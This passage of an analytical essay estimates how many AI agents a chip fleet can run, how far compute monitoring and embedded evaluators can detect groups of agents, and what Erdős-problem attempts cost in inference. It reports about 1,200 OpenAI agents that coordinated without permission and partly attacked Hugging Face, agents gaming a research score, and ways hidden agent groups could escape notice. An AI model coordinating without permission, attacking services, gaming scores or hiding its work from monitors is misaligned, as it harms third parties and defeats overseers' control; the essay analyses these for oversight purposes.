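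If the same trend held for OpenAI's chips, 460 tokens per second would have become about 800 in a year. A registry that counted only H100e would not show that increase. But agents that keep long texts in memory take up more of each chip than chatbot users do.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many GB300-class chips that memory could equip and how many agents those chips could run. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the estimated worldwide total is 33 to 171 million agents at once on today's most capable models, or billions on efficient open-weight models.

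A forecast discussed below puts the chips made in those three years at 96 million H100e. If that is about right, each H100e would run between 0.3 and 1.8 of these agents. One agent may do more than one person's workday in 24 hours, so this range doesn't directly contradict the figure of 15 digital workers. But the range suggests that for long, memory-heavy work the true number could be near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, which corresponds to 0.8 workers per H100e.

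### Exchanging copies for speed

The digital-worker estimate leaves out how fast each instance runs. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) accounts for speed. This supplement to *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within three years, estimates what a developer could do with 1,000 inference chips of a kind Dean expected to exist in 2027. Each chip would combine 60 pieces of silicon the size of an H100 and have the arithmetic capacity of 100 H100s, 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second. Together, the thousand chips count as 100,000 H100e.

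The model has 10 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, so its weights take up 5 terabytes. To run as many copies as possible, the developer puts the whole model on every chip. Dean sets aside some memory for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for KV caches. A copy working with 20,000 tokens of text needs 25 gigabytes of cache, so 440 copies fit on one chip and 440,000 on a thousand. For each new token, the chip has to read the weights and all the caches, or 16 terabytes, which it can do 45 times a second.

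To make the copies fast, the developer spreads the model over ten chips and serves only ten copies on each group. The ten chips have a combined bandwidth of 7,200 terabytes per second and need to read only about 5.3 terabytes per token. Each copy then writes about 1,350 tokens per second, but there are just 1,000 copies. The middle row of this table applies the same arithmetic to an arrangement between the two:

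| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on each chip, 440 copies per chip | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Model on each chip, 10 copies per chip | 10,000 | 137 | 1.4 million |
| Model across 10 chips, 10 copies per group | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The fast copies run 30 times as fast as the slow ones, but together they write only about a fifteenth as much. Nearly all the loss comes from the smaller batch, as the middle row shows. A chip running only ten copies spends most of its time reading weights, and each read serves only those ten copies. Spreading the model over ten chips then makes each copy ten times faster with almost no loss of total output.

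That last step is unrealistic on current hardware because Dean assumes that the ten chips lose no time communicating. A standard model with 250 layers needs about 1,000 exchanges among its processors for every token. At 1,350 tokens per second, each exchange would have to take less than a millionth of a second, but a message now takes roughly a millionth of a second to pass from one GPU to its neighbour. Dean thinks communication would probably not change his curves much, but the delays that limit serving speed today suggest that 1,350 is optimistic.

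The estimate for the slow arrangement is also optimistic. A model with 10 trillion active parameters, or one that needs as much compute to run, takes 2 × 10^13 FLOP per token. Writing 19.8 million tokens per second would therefore take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second, the entire peak output of 100,000 H100e at 4-bit precision. If the chips reached 30 percent of their peak, the top of Epoch AI's range for inference, they would write about 6 million tokens per second. Running the copies 30 times as fast would then reduce total output by a factor of four or five instead of 15. Slower communication would increase that factor again, so 15 is only illustrative.

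### The forecast for the end of 2027

Dean uses this exchange to project how many AI researchers a leading developer might run. By the end of 2027, he expects about 1 million copies of a superintelligent model working at 50 times human thinking speed, which he takes to be 500 words per second. They would use 6 percent of the company's compute. His detailed table gives lower numbers for the last quarter of 2027, with 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens per second. The first projection implies about 2.6 times as much total output as the table.

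Both are forecasts that depend on the scenario around them. Dean expects AI researchers to improve the algorithms so much that the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable. He describes his projections of world chip production as relatively well informed, and the later parts as far more dependent on the scenario's rapid progress.

Events can already test some of the hardware assumptions:

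| | Dean's forecast | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's fleet | 1 million H100e on average in 2025 | OpenAI: 386,000 at the start of 2025, 1.74 million at the end |
| World total, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 12 to 16 million in operation |
| Growth in compute of new chips | about 2.3 times a year | about 2.5 times a year since 2024 |
| Leading company's inference for customers in 2025 | 30 percent of its compute | roughly half for OpenAI |

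If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily through 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100e, close to Dean's figure. The world total comes from Epoch AI, which subtracts chips that companies have bought but probably not yet installed, so Dean's 18 million may be only slightly too high. The growth rate for new chips comes from Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports even faster growth over a longer period, with the world's total capacity growing about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Dean had projected 2.25 times a year.

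Dean's forecast requires a leading company to have about 15 million H100e in the last quarter of 2027. OpenAI would have to roughly triple its fleet in both 2026 and 2027, after quadrupling it in both 2024 and 2025. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. So a fleet of that size is plausible, though it wouldn't make the models running on it superintelligent.

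### What changes when a fleet changes jobs

Epoch AI's interval for digital workers becomes more informative when turned around, to ask how many chips a collective of a given size would need. For a million digital workers, the answers are these:

| Epoch AI's estimate | Chips for a million workers | Share of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 1.2 million H100e | 69 percent |
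| Median | 69,000 H100e | 4 percent |
| High end of the interval | 1,600 H100e | 0.1 percent |

Running a million digital workers would take most of the compute of one of the world's largest AI developers at the low end of the estimates, but only a small cluster at the high end. The common claim that running large numbers of workers requires a large, visible fleet is therefore right only near the low end. Smaller groups need much less compute, even at the median. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers have around 10,000 staff combined, and the same number of digital workers would need fewer than 700 H100e.

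An outsider who detects a large fleet of chips learns only its capacity, not what the chips are used for. Suppose that at the end of 2025 OpenAI moved a tenth of its inference chips from serving customers to running agents on its own projects. By the median conversion, those 87,000 H100e could do the work of about 1.3 million people. OpenAI would not need new chips, buildings or power contracts, so the fleet would look the same from outside.

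Dean's forecast includes a much larger shift of this kind. The share of the leading company's compute used for internal work, such as generating training data, running experiments and running AI researchers, rises from 28 percent in 2025 to 63 percent by the end of 2027. The share used to serve customers falls from 30 percent to 13 percent. Because the fleet grows about fifteenfold in the same period, the company would still use more chips for customers than before, and customers might not notice the shift.

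A large enough diversion could leave indirect signs. Customers might face tighter usage limits or slower answers, and revenue might stop growing as fast as the number of chips. But shortages, price changes and a popular new model can have similar effects.

Analysts already have trouble separating the different uses of these companies' compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says it is unclear how much of Google DeepMind's compute and research supports Google's ordinary business. It is also debatable whether OpenAI's total should include chips on which cloud companies run its models for their own customers. Partly for such reasons, Epoch AI's interval for DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from 1 million to 2.5 million H100e. At 15 workers per H100e, that difference could run more than 20 million digital workers.

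Analysts also cannot tell from the hardware whether it runs many slow copies or a few fast ones, as Astra Ultrafast's use of ordinary GPUs showed. Power use might differ somewhat because running a few fast copies takes less arithmetic, but an outsider could not conclude anything from that without knowing what else was running.

### Whether more copies achieve more

All these numbers measure how much a fleet can write, which may be a poor guide to how much it can achieve. Trammell (2026) explains why in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least make twice as much of the same product, but a laboratory that doubles its researchers may only make the same discovery twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

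Extra researchers therefore help only as far as someone can split the research into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. In standard economic models, research has diminishing returns, but enough researchers could still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell adds a ceiling, which rises only as people or AI systems develop better tools for working in parallel, such as software that coordinates a team of agents.

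How much this matters for AI research depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, nothing changes. If it rises more slowly, progress could still accelerate without limit, but later than the usual models predict. If it rises too slowly, growth becomes faster but doesn't keep accelerating.

Unlike human colleagues, copies of one model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AI systems take over research. But the copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually learn to make the copies more varied.

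Nobody has measured where the ceiling is. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much they achieve in a fixed time. His argument shows that a million AI researchers could achieve much less than a million times as much as one, but we won't know how much less until someone runs this experiment. The argument is also weak for work that splits into separate jobs, because a million agents that each answer a different customer, or check a different piece of software for flaws, barely need to coordinate.

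When copies start to duplicate one another's work, a developer can run fewer copies at a higher speed. Dean expects developers to shift toward this in 2028 as the returns to extra copies fall. The experiments would still take as long as before.

In his forecast, Dean keeps the share of compute for running AI researchers at 6 percent because a larger number of them would have too few chips for experiments. By the end of 2027, experiments get 35 percent, or about 9 H100e for each of the 600,000 copies. Dean estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10,000 H100s for experiments and had perhaps 1,000 employees, or 10 chips per employee. The ratio is almost the same, but each copy thinks about 32 times as fast as a person, so the experimental compute for each hour of human-speed thinking falls by a factor of nearly 40. AI researchers in that position would have to choose their experiments much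 more carefully than people do now, or spend much of their time waiting.

The chips that run AI researchers, then, are only a small part of what AI research needs. A large developer already has chips for experiments in the same data centers, so adding AI researchers need not change how its fleet looks. Someone who hides 10,000 digital workers on a few hundred rented chips has no extra chips for experiments, and could use those workers for software or analysis far more easily than for building a better model.

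## Small groups of agents inside a large fleet

A group of agents can have a collective advantage with far fewer than a million workers. Three much smaller groups became publicly known in 2026: nine agents that worked on a research problem for Anthropic, about 1,200 at OpenAI that coordinated without permission, and about 30,000 that do research and engineering inside Anthropic every day. If the largest of these is a small part of its developer's fleet, then the claim that compute monitoring can detect large numbers of agents holds only for much larger groups.

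### Nine agents and two researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents run a research project with very little human help. AI safety researchers worry that people will one day have to supervise models smarter than themselves, and the project studied a small version of that problem. A weak language model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The agents had to find a training method that makes the stronger model almost as good as it would have been with correct labels.

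The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{strong}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here *a* is the student's accuracy with the new method, *a*<sub>weak</sub> is the teacher's accuracy, and *a*<sub>strong</sub> is the student's accuracy when trained with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and a student trained with correct labels is right 80 percent of the time, recovering 23 percent of the gap would bring the student to about 65 percent accuracy, and recovering 97 percent to about 79 percent.

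The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion, both tiny by current standards, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a cost of about $18,000 for tokens and model training, or $22 per agent-hour.

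Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed computing environment with tools for training models. The agents could post findings on a shared forum and copy each other's code. A separate server held the correct labels and scored the predictions they submitted. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction and let it plan the rest.

When Wen and colleagues ran nine agents without the different directions, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. This is the duplication that Trammell expects from copies of one model. But both groups had nine agents, so the comparison can't show how far a single agent would have got in 800 hours.

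The comparison with people also favors the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning old methods rather than inventing new ones. The agents could submit unlimited predictions, and some of them gamed the score, for example by training with many random seeds and keeping the luckiest result. To check for this, Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. The best one worked on both mathematics and programming, the other only on mathematics.

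Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. The method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, well below the best, and they suspect that they applied it badly. The Decoder therefore goes a little too far in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* when it says that the results vanished in production. Still, nobody has shown that the agents' discoveries help a large model.

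The agents beat two people at a narrow problem that a computer could score, and people had chosen both the problem and the scoring method. The work took little hardware, which matters to anyone monitoring compute. If all $18,000 had gone on renting H100s at, say, $2 an hour, it would have paid for 75 of them for five days.

### How many chips the larger groups need

The other two groups were part of much larger operations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that coordinated without permission between July 8 and July 13, 2026. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the same experiments, so the 1,200 were at most about 6 percent of the total.

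According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing ordinary, authorised research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform.

An agent that writes continuously at about 54 tokens per second, the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, uses roughly 0.12 H100e, based on the digital-worker estimate's average of 460 tokens per second per H100e. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts each.

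| Group | Agents | Chips | Power | With ten times the chips per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 9 | 1 H100e | 1 kW | 11 H100e, 12 kW |
| OpenAI's unauthorised group | 1,200 | 140 H100e | 155 kW | 1,400 H100e, 1.5 MW |
| Anthropic's research platform | 30,000 | 3,500 H100e | 3.9 MW | 35,000 H100e, 39 MW |

The figure for nine agents covers only their share of a larger server and excludes the chips they used to train their small models.

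Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100e, so the 30,000 agents would take up about 0.3 percent of it. The true share could be lower because agents spend part of their time waiting for tools, or higher because Anthropic's models may need more compute per token than GPT-5 did and agents often keep long texts in memory.

If the estimate is ten times too low, the agents take up 3 percent of the fleet. The forecast of agent numbers based on memory shipments gives only 0.3 to 1.8 agents per H100e, so 30,000 agents would need between 17,000 and 100,000 H100e, or up to 8 percent of the fleet. Even 100,000 H100e is much smaller than the uncertainty about how much compute Anthropic uses in total, since Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the fleet runs from 842,000 to 1.717 million H100e.

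A group of agents using 100,000 H100e can go unnoticed only because it sits inside a larger fleet. On its own site, it would draw about 110 megawatts and be hard to overlook. A group using 140 H100s would be easy to miss even on its own site, because it would fill only 18 servers.

A group of 30,000 agents has a small compute footprint. Yet at Epoch AI's median of 2.7 million tokens per workday, the group would produce about 52,000 workdays of output every day, several times as many as the combined staff of the leading AI developers work. But the agents also need chips for their experiments. If each agent had ten, as OpenAI's employees did in 2024 by Dean's estimate, the experiments would take 300,000 H100e, a quarter of Anthropic's fleet.

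### What the developer can see

A developer runs the software that starts the agents, so it can count them, look up which team or project each belongs to, and read what they did. It doesn't have to infer any of this from its power use.

Anthropic checks every action of its internal agents with an automated monitor, usually within seconds and before the action takes effect. Mint reports that in August the system analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A second system looks for slower problems, including ones that develop across several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those go to people. These figures come from Anthropic, and they don't measure how much the monitors missed.

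Anthropic can also break down its compute use by purpose. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. The safety share was about 12 percent for research driven by AI.

Compute accounting is good at revealing undeclared projects. If someone inside the company quietly ran 30,000 agents, the 3,500 H100e they used would have to appear under some team's name. Accounting was less suited to detecting the July group, because OpenAI itself had launched those agents and had already set aside chips for them. Agents that are already running can begin to coordinate without changing total compute use.

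Whether it changed in July is unclear. METR's work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, including how OpenAI noticed the group and whether compute use played any part. METR's evidence came from the agents' records. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. There was so much text that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

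### Outsiders inside the company

The July investigation was a short visit after something had gone wrong. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a permanent version, in which independent evaluators would work inside AI companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can watch models during training and speak directly to staff. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

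METR ran a pilot study of the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published it as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI since September. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR may object to these in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

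Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Not knowing the architecture makes it harder to work out how many instances a given number of chips could run, although evaluators with access to the logs could count the agents. The restriction on customer data may matter more, because evaluators would have trouble finding an internal project disguised as customer traffic.

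OpenAI announced its first arrangements on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave or work internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to staff, depending on their task. METR will concentrate on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI studying, among other questions, whether models try to subvert human control when the company uses them internally.

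Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the arrangements and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but agrees that they don't have employee-level access.

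The narrow scope of these assignments is their main weakness for detecting groups of agents. The assignments ITPro describes cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and none includes accounting for everything that runs on OpenAI's chips. To do that, someone would have to compare the company's compute records with a list of its projects and look for compute that no project explains. Apollo Research might still come across an unauthorised group while it studies internal use.

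A longer review at Anthropic gives an idea of what insiders can learn. METR worked there from August 12 to October 29, with access to data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this review began before the embedded evaluators' work and is separate from it. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that METR saw three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October.

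METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Most of that AI was assisting people, not working alone. If METR is right, people and agents working together roughly doubled the pace of progress, and an observer tracking the growth of Anthropic's training compute would have had no reason to suspect it.

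The evidence for this is hard to check. METR estimates an acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times and calls its estimate of AI's contribution very uncertain. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it was confidential and could help other developers speed up. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, and METR depends on the company to invite it. Evaluators at two large developers also cannot notice a customer elsewhere who spends $18,000 on nine agents.

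### Work that still takes millions of agents

Replacing a large part of a national workforce is the clearest example of a use that would strain even a very large fleet. At the median of 69,000 H100e per million digital workers, doing the work of 100 million people would take 6.9 million H100e, about half of all the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025. A single organisation would need far less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes hypothetical companies of 100 people doing the work of 100,000, which would take 6,900 H100e at the same rate.

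The essay also warns of governments that watch whole populations and of influence campaigns that tailor their messages to each person. The number of agents these need depends on how much attention each person gets. In a country of 50 million people, giving each person an agent that writes all day would require 5.9 million H100e, more than three times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. But a campaign that processed 10,000 tokens a day for each person would need only about 12,600 H100e, because one agent could handle hundreds of people in turn.

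Deadlines have a similar effect. Suppose an agent takes an hour to check one piece of software for flaws, and there are a million pieces to check. A million agents, using about 117,000 H100e, would finish in an hour, while 30,000 agents would need about 33 hours. Only someone who couldn't wait until the next day would need the larger group.

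## Quality bought with inference: GPT-6 Astra on open Erdős problems

Developers can often get better answers from a model by using more compute each time they run it, which researchers call inference scaling. If superhuman quality takes a great deal of inference, a single brilliant instance needs far more compute than the minimum required to run the model. Compute monitoring might then detect such an instance, even though this is the case it is expected to miss.

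Mathematics provides some of the best evidence on how much inference high-quality work needs, because computers can check the answers and a few researchers have published what the answers cost.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists 1,217 of them on a website, and 652 were unsolved in August 2026. He chose 68 of these for a test of AI models. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, each problem had to be one whose solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

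The models could prove or disprove each conjecture, but they had to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model worked without human help or internet access, but it had copies of 476,000 mathematics papers and could hand parts of the work to subagents. It got one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

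Astra's failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each, more than the rules allowed. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test used Sol's rates, and Astra's turned out to be about twice as high. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this afterwards and threw out a third solution, which had cost $405.

They also made many further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different settings. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five problems:

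| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Together, the attempts cost more than $220,000. The 14 successful ones cost about $4,600, or 2 percent of that. Most of the rest went on 172 attempts at 56 problems that Astra did not solve.

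### How more inference helps

One way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer, so that it can try an approach, see it fail and try another. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes models going from a tenth of a minute of reasoning to around a hundred minutes in about a year. Astra's longest successful attempt took 50 times longer than that.

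A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem. This helps only if the developer can pick out a correct answer. In Epoch AI's test the Lean checker does this almost perfectly, so one valid proof among a thousand failures is enough. Someone who asks a model a thousand times for a business strategy has no such checker, so the extra answers help much less.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

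$$P(n) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For a problem with *p* = 1/3, three attempts give a 70 percent chance of success and ten give 98 percent, so further attempts add almost nothing. For a problem with *p* = 1/1,000, ten attempts give about a 1 percent chance and a thousand give 63 percent. So *n* attempts will solve most of the problems whose *p* is well above 1/*n* and few of the others.

This is one reason gains tend to follow the logarithm of spending. The mathematician Terence Tao says Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Suppose as many problems have a *p* between 1/10 and 1/100 as between 1/100 and 1/1,000, and so on down. Then every tenfold increase in spending adds about the same number of solutions. Longer reasoning can show the same pattern. If each step of an argument has ten plausible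 continuations and only one is useful, searching one step further takes ten times as much compute.

Neither argument holds in general, because the curve depends on how difficulty is spread across the problems. Astra's results loosely fit a logarithmic curve. The benchmark run would have cost about $20,000 with the $300 limit enforced, and it produced two solutions. Spending eleven times as much produced five. If that pattern continued, three more solutions would take total spending to over $2 million, but two points can't establish a curve, and the extra attempts were unsystematic. An earlier example provides equally limited evidence. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 hard problems in one run and eight over two runs, so doubling the spending increased the number solved by a third.

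### A better model or more money

Sol's tokens cost half as much as Astra's, so Sol got about twice as many for $300, but it still solved nothing. Astra's two solutions to Sol's none are unlikely to be luck, because Astra solved problems 74 and 126 again in all eight of its further attempts, each time for less than $300. The other four models made eight attempts in total at these two problems, and all of them failed. On these problems, whatever OpenAI changed between Sol and Astra helped more than doubling the inference did. How much more is unknown, since nobody has reported running Sol with $3,000 or $30,000 per problem.

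Later results support the same conclusion. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased internal model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the test, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them in those manuscripts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used roughly as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If that is right, a newer model did in hours what Astra could not do in 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems.

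The comparison isn't controlled, though. OpenAI's model didn't have to produce a Lean proof within a fixed budget, and writing one can be much harder than finding the argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier OpenAI proof that took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to prove a deep result that the English one could cite. OpenAI also told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model. Checking the proofs in Lean can confirm that they're correct, but not how much inference it took to find them.

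### Whether this is a quality advantage

A quality advantage means solving problems that more time or more colleagues would not have solved, and an open problem may not be one of these. Tao points out that some Erdős problems stayed open for 50 years because hardly anyone tried them. Bloom chose his 68 problems partly to avoid such neglected ones, and most have had a good deal of attention. Problem 1, which Astra disproved, goes back to 1931. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed, and experts have not yet digested Astra's proofs.

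The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, shows how hard the distinction is to draw. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several Lean checkers. It also reports that mathematicians are working through a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote it without AI and had shared it with colleagues months earlier. If Masullo's proof is correct, people could solve even this problem without AI, given enough time.

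Mathematical ability also doesn't guarantee ability elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives Astra a record 170 on the mathematical version of its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, but only 164 on the software version, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. Because Astra could use subagents, some of its success may have come from dividing the work among them, which is a collective advantage. The test is good evidence that Astra can do original mathematics that experts value, but weak evidence about its ability in strategy, persuasion or biology, which worry governments more.

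### From dollars to chips

Astra's successful attempts typically cost about $15 an hour, which would rent seven or eight H100s at $2 an hour each, or roughly one server. At that rate, the $300 budget would run out after 20 hours, well before the 72-hour limit. Spread over the full 72 hours, it would come to about $4 an hour, enough to rent two H100s.

But $300 paid to OpenAI may correspond to much less hardware than $300 would rent, because OpenAI's prices may be well above its costs. Token counts give a rough check. At Astra's standard price of $50 per million output tokens, $300 buys at most 6 million tokens, which one H100e would generate in 3.6 hours at the digital-worker estimate's average of 460 tokens per second.

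| Spending | Chips the money would rent | Chips the tokens would need |
|---|---|---|
| One $300 attempt | 150 H100-hours | 3.6 H100-hours |
| All attempts, $220,000 | 110,000 H100-hours | 2,700 H100-hours |
| $220,000 as time on OpenAI's whole end-2025 fleet | just under 4 minutes | 5.5 seconds |

The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of about 40. The token-based estimate is probably too low, because Astra may use more compute per token than GPT-5 did, and because an agent that rereads long texts uses a lot of compute even when it writes little. Even by the higher estimate, Epoch AI's entire effort, spread over a month, would have occupied about 150 H100s.

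### Few and expensive

The philosopher Toby Ord and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, have argued that if quality depends on heavy inference, the first superhuman instances will be few and expensive. A developer that had just trained a superhuman model could not immediately run millions of copies, because each copy would need too many chips. This would seem to help a monitor, since only the richest organisations could afford such an instance at first and its compute bill would stand out. However, laws that count only training compute would miss it.

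How much a job like this would stand out depends on whose chips it runs on. A job that occupied a tenth of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet for a month would need 174,000 H100e. At $2 an hour each, it would cost $250 million, more than a thousand times what Epoch AI spent on all its attempts. A $1 million job would need only about 700 H100s for a month, or 0.04 percent of the fleet. OpenAI's own accountants could find a job of that size, but it would not be visible to someone watching the company's buildings.

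Even if every instance took the seven or eight chips that $15 an hour would rent, half of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet could run about 116,000 instances. That is about a hundredth of the 13 million digital workers the same chips could support at the median estimate, but still more than ten times the combined staff of the leading AI developers.

The argument is much stronger for small groups. Someone with 100 H100s would need almost seven months for the $1 million job, and someone without chips would have to pay a cloud company or an AI developer, which would leave a record. So expensive inference mostly delays small groups from using superhuman quality, and does little to reveal a large developer that already has it.

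Time also limits how much inference one instance can do. The Sequoia Capital introduction expresses the hope that models will eventually reason for hundreds of thousands of hours on a problem. A hundred thousand hours is over 11 years. Anyone who wanted the answer sooner would need faster serving or many instances in parallel, so a quality advantage would start to require the same hardware as an advantage in speed or numbers.

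### How long the expense lasts

The usual reply to Ord and Greenblatt is that the cost of a given task falls quickly. In March 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that it falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, the $250 million job would cost $250,000 after three years and need about 174 chips for a month instead of 174,000. Nobody has shown that the trend holds for research at the edge of a model's ability, but even a threefold fall each year would bring the cost below $10 million in three years.

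Developers can also train later models to reach similar answers with far fewer tokens. They run a model at great length, keep the reasoning that led to correct answers and train the next model on it. Lean suits this well because its checker can reject wrong proofs automatically. The developer runs the long search once, and every later instance benefits. It is less clear how well this works in subjects without a reliable checker.

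Published costs for AI mathematics are counted too inconsistently to show how fast prices are falling. In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its agent AlphaProof Nexus had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. The Russian article *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) gives the cost as several hundred dollars per solved problem, while The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress* can be read as giving several hundred dollars for all nine. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the nine solved statements came from only seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously solved four of those seven.

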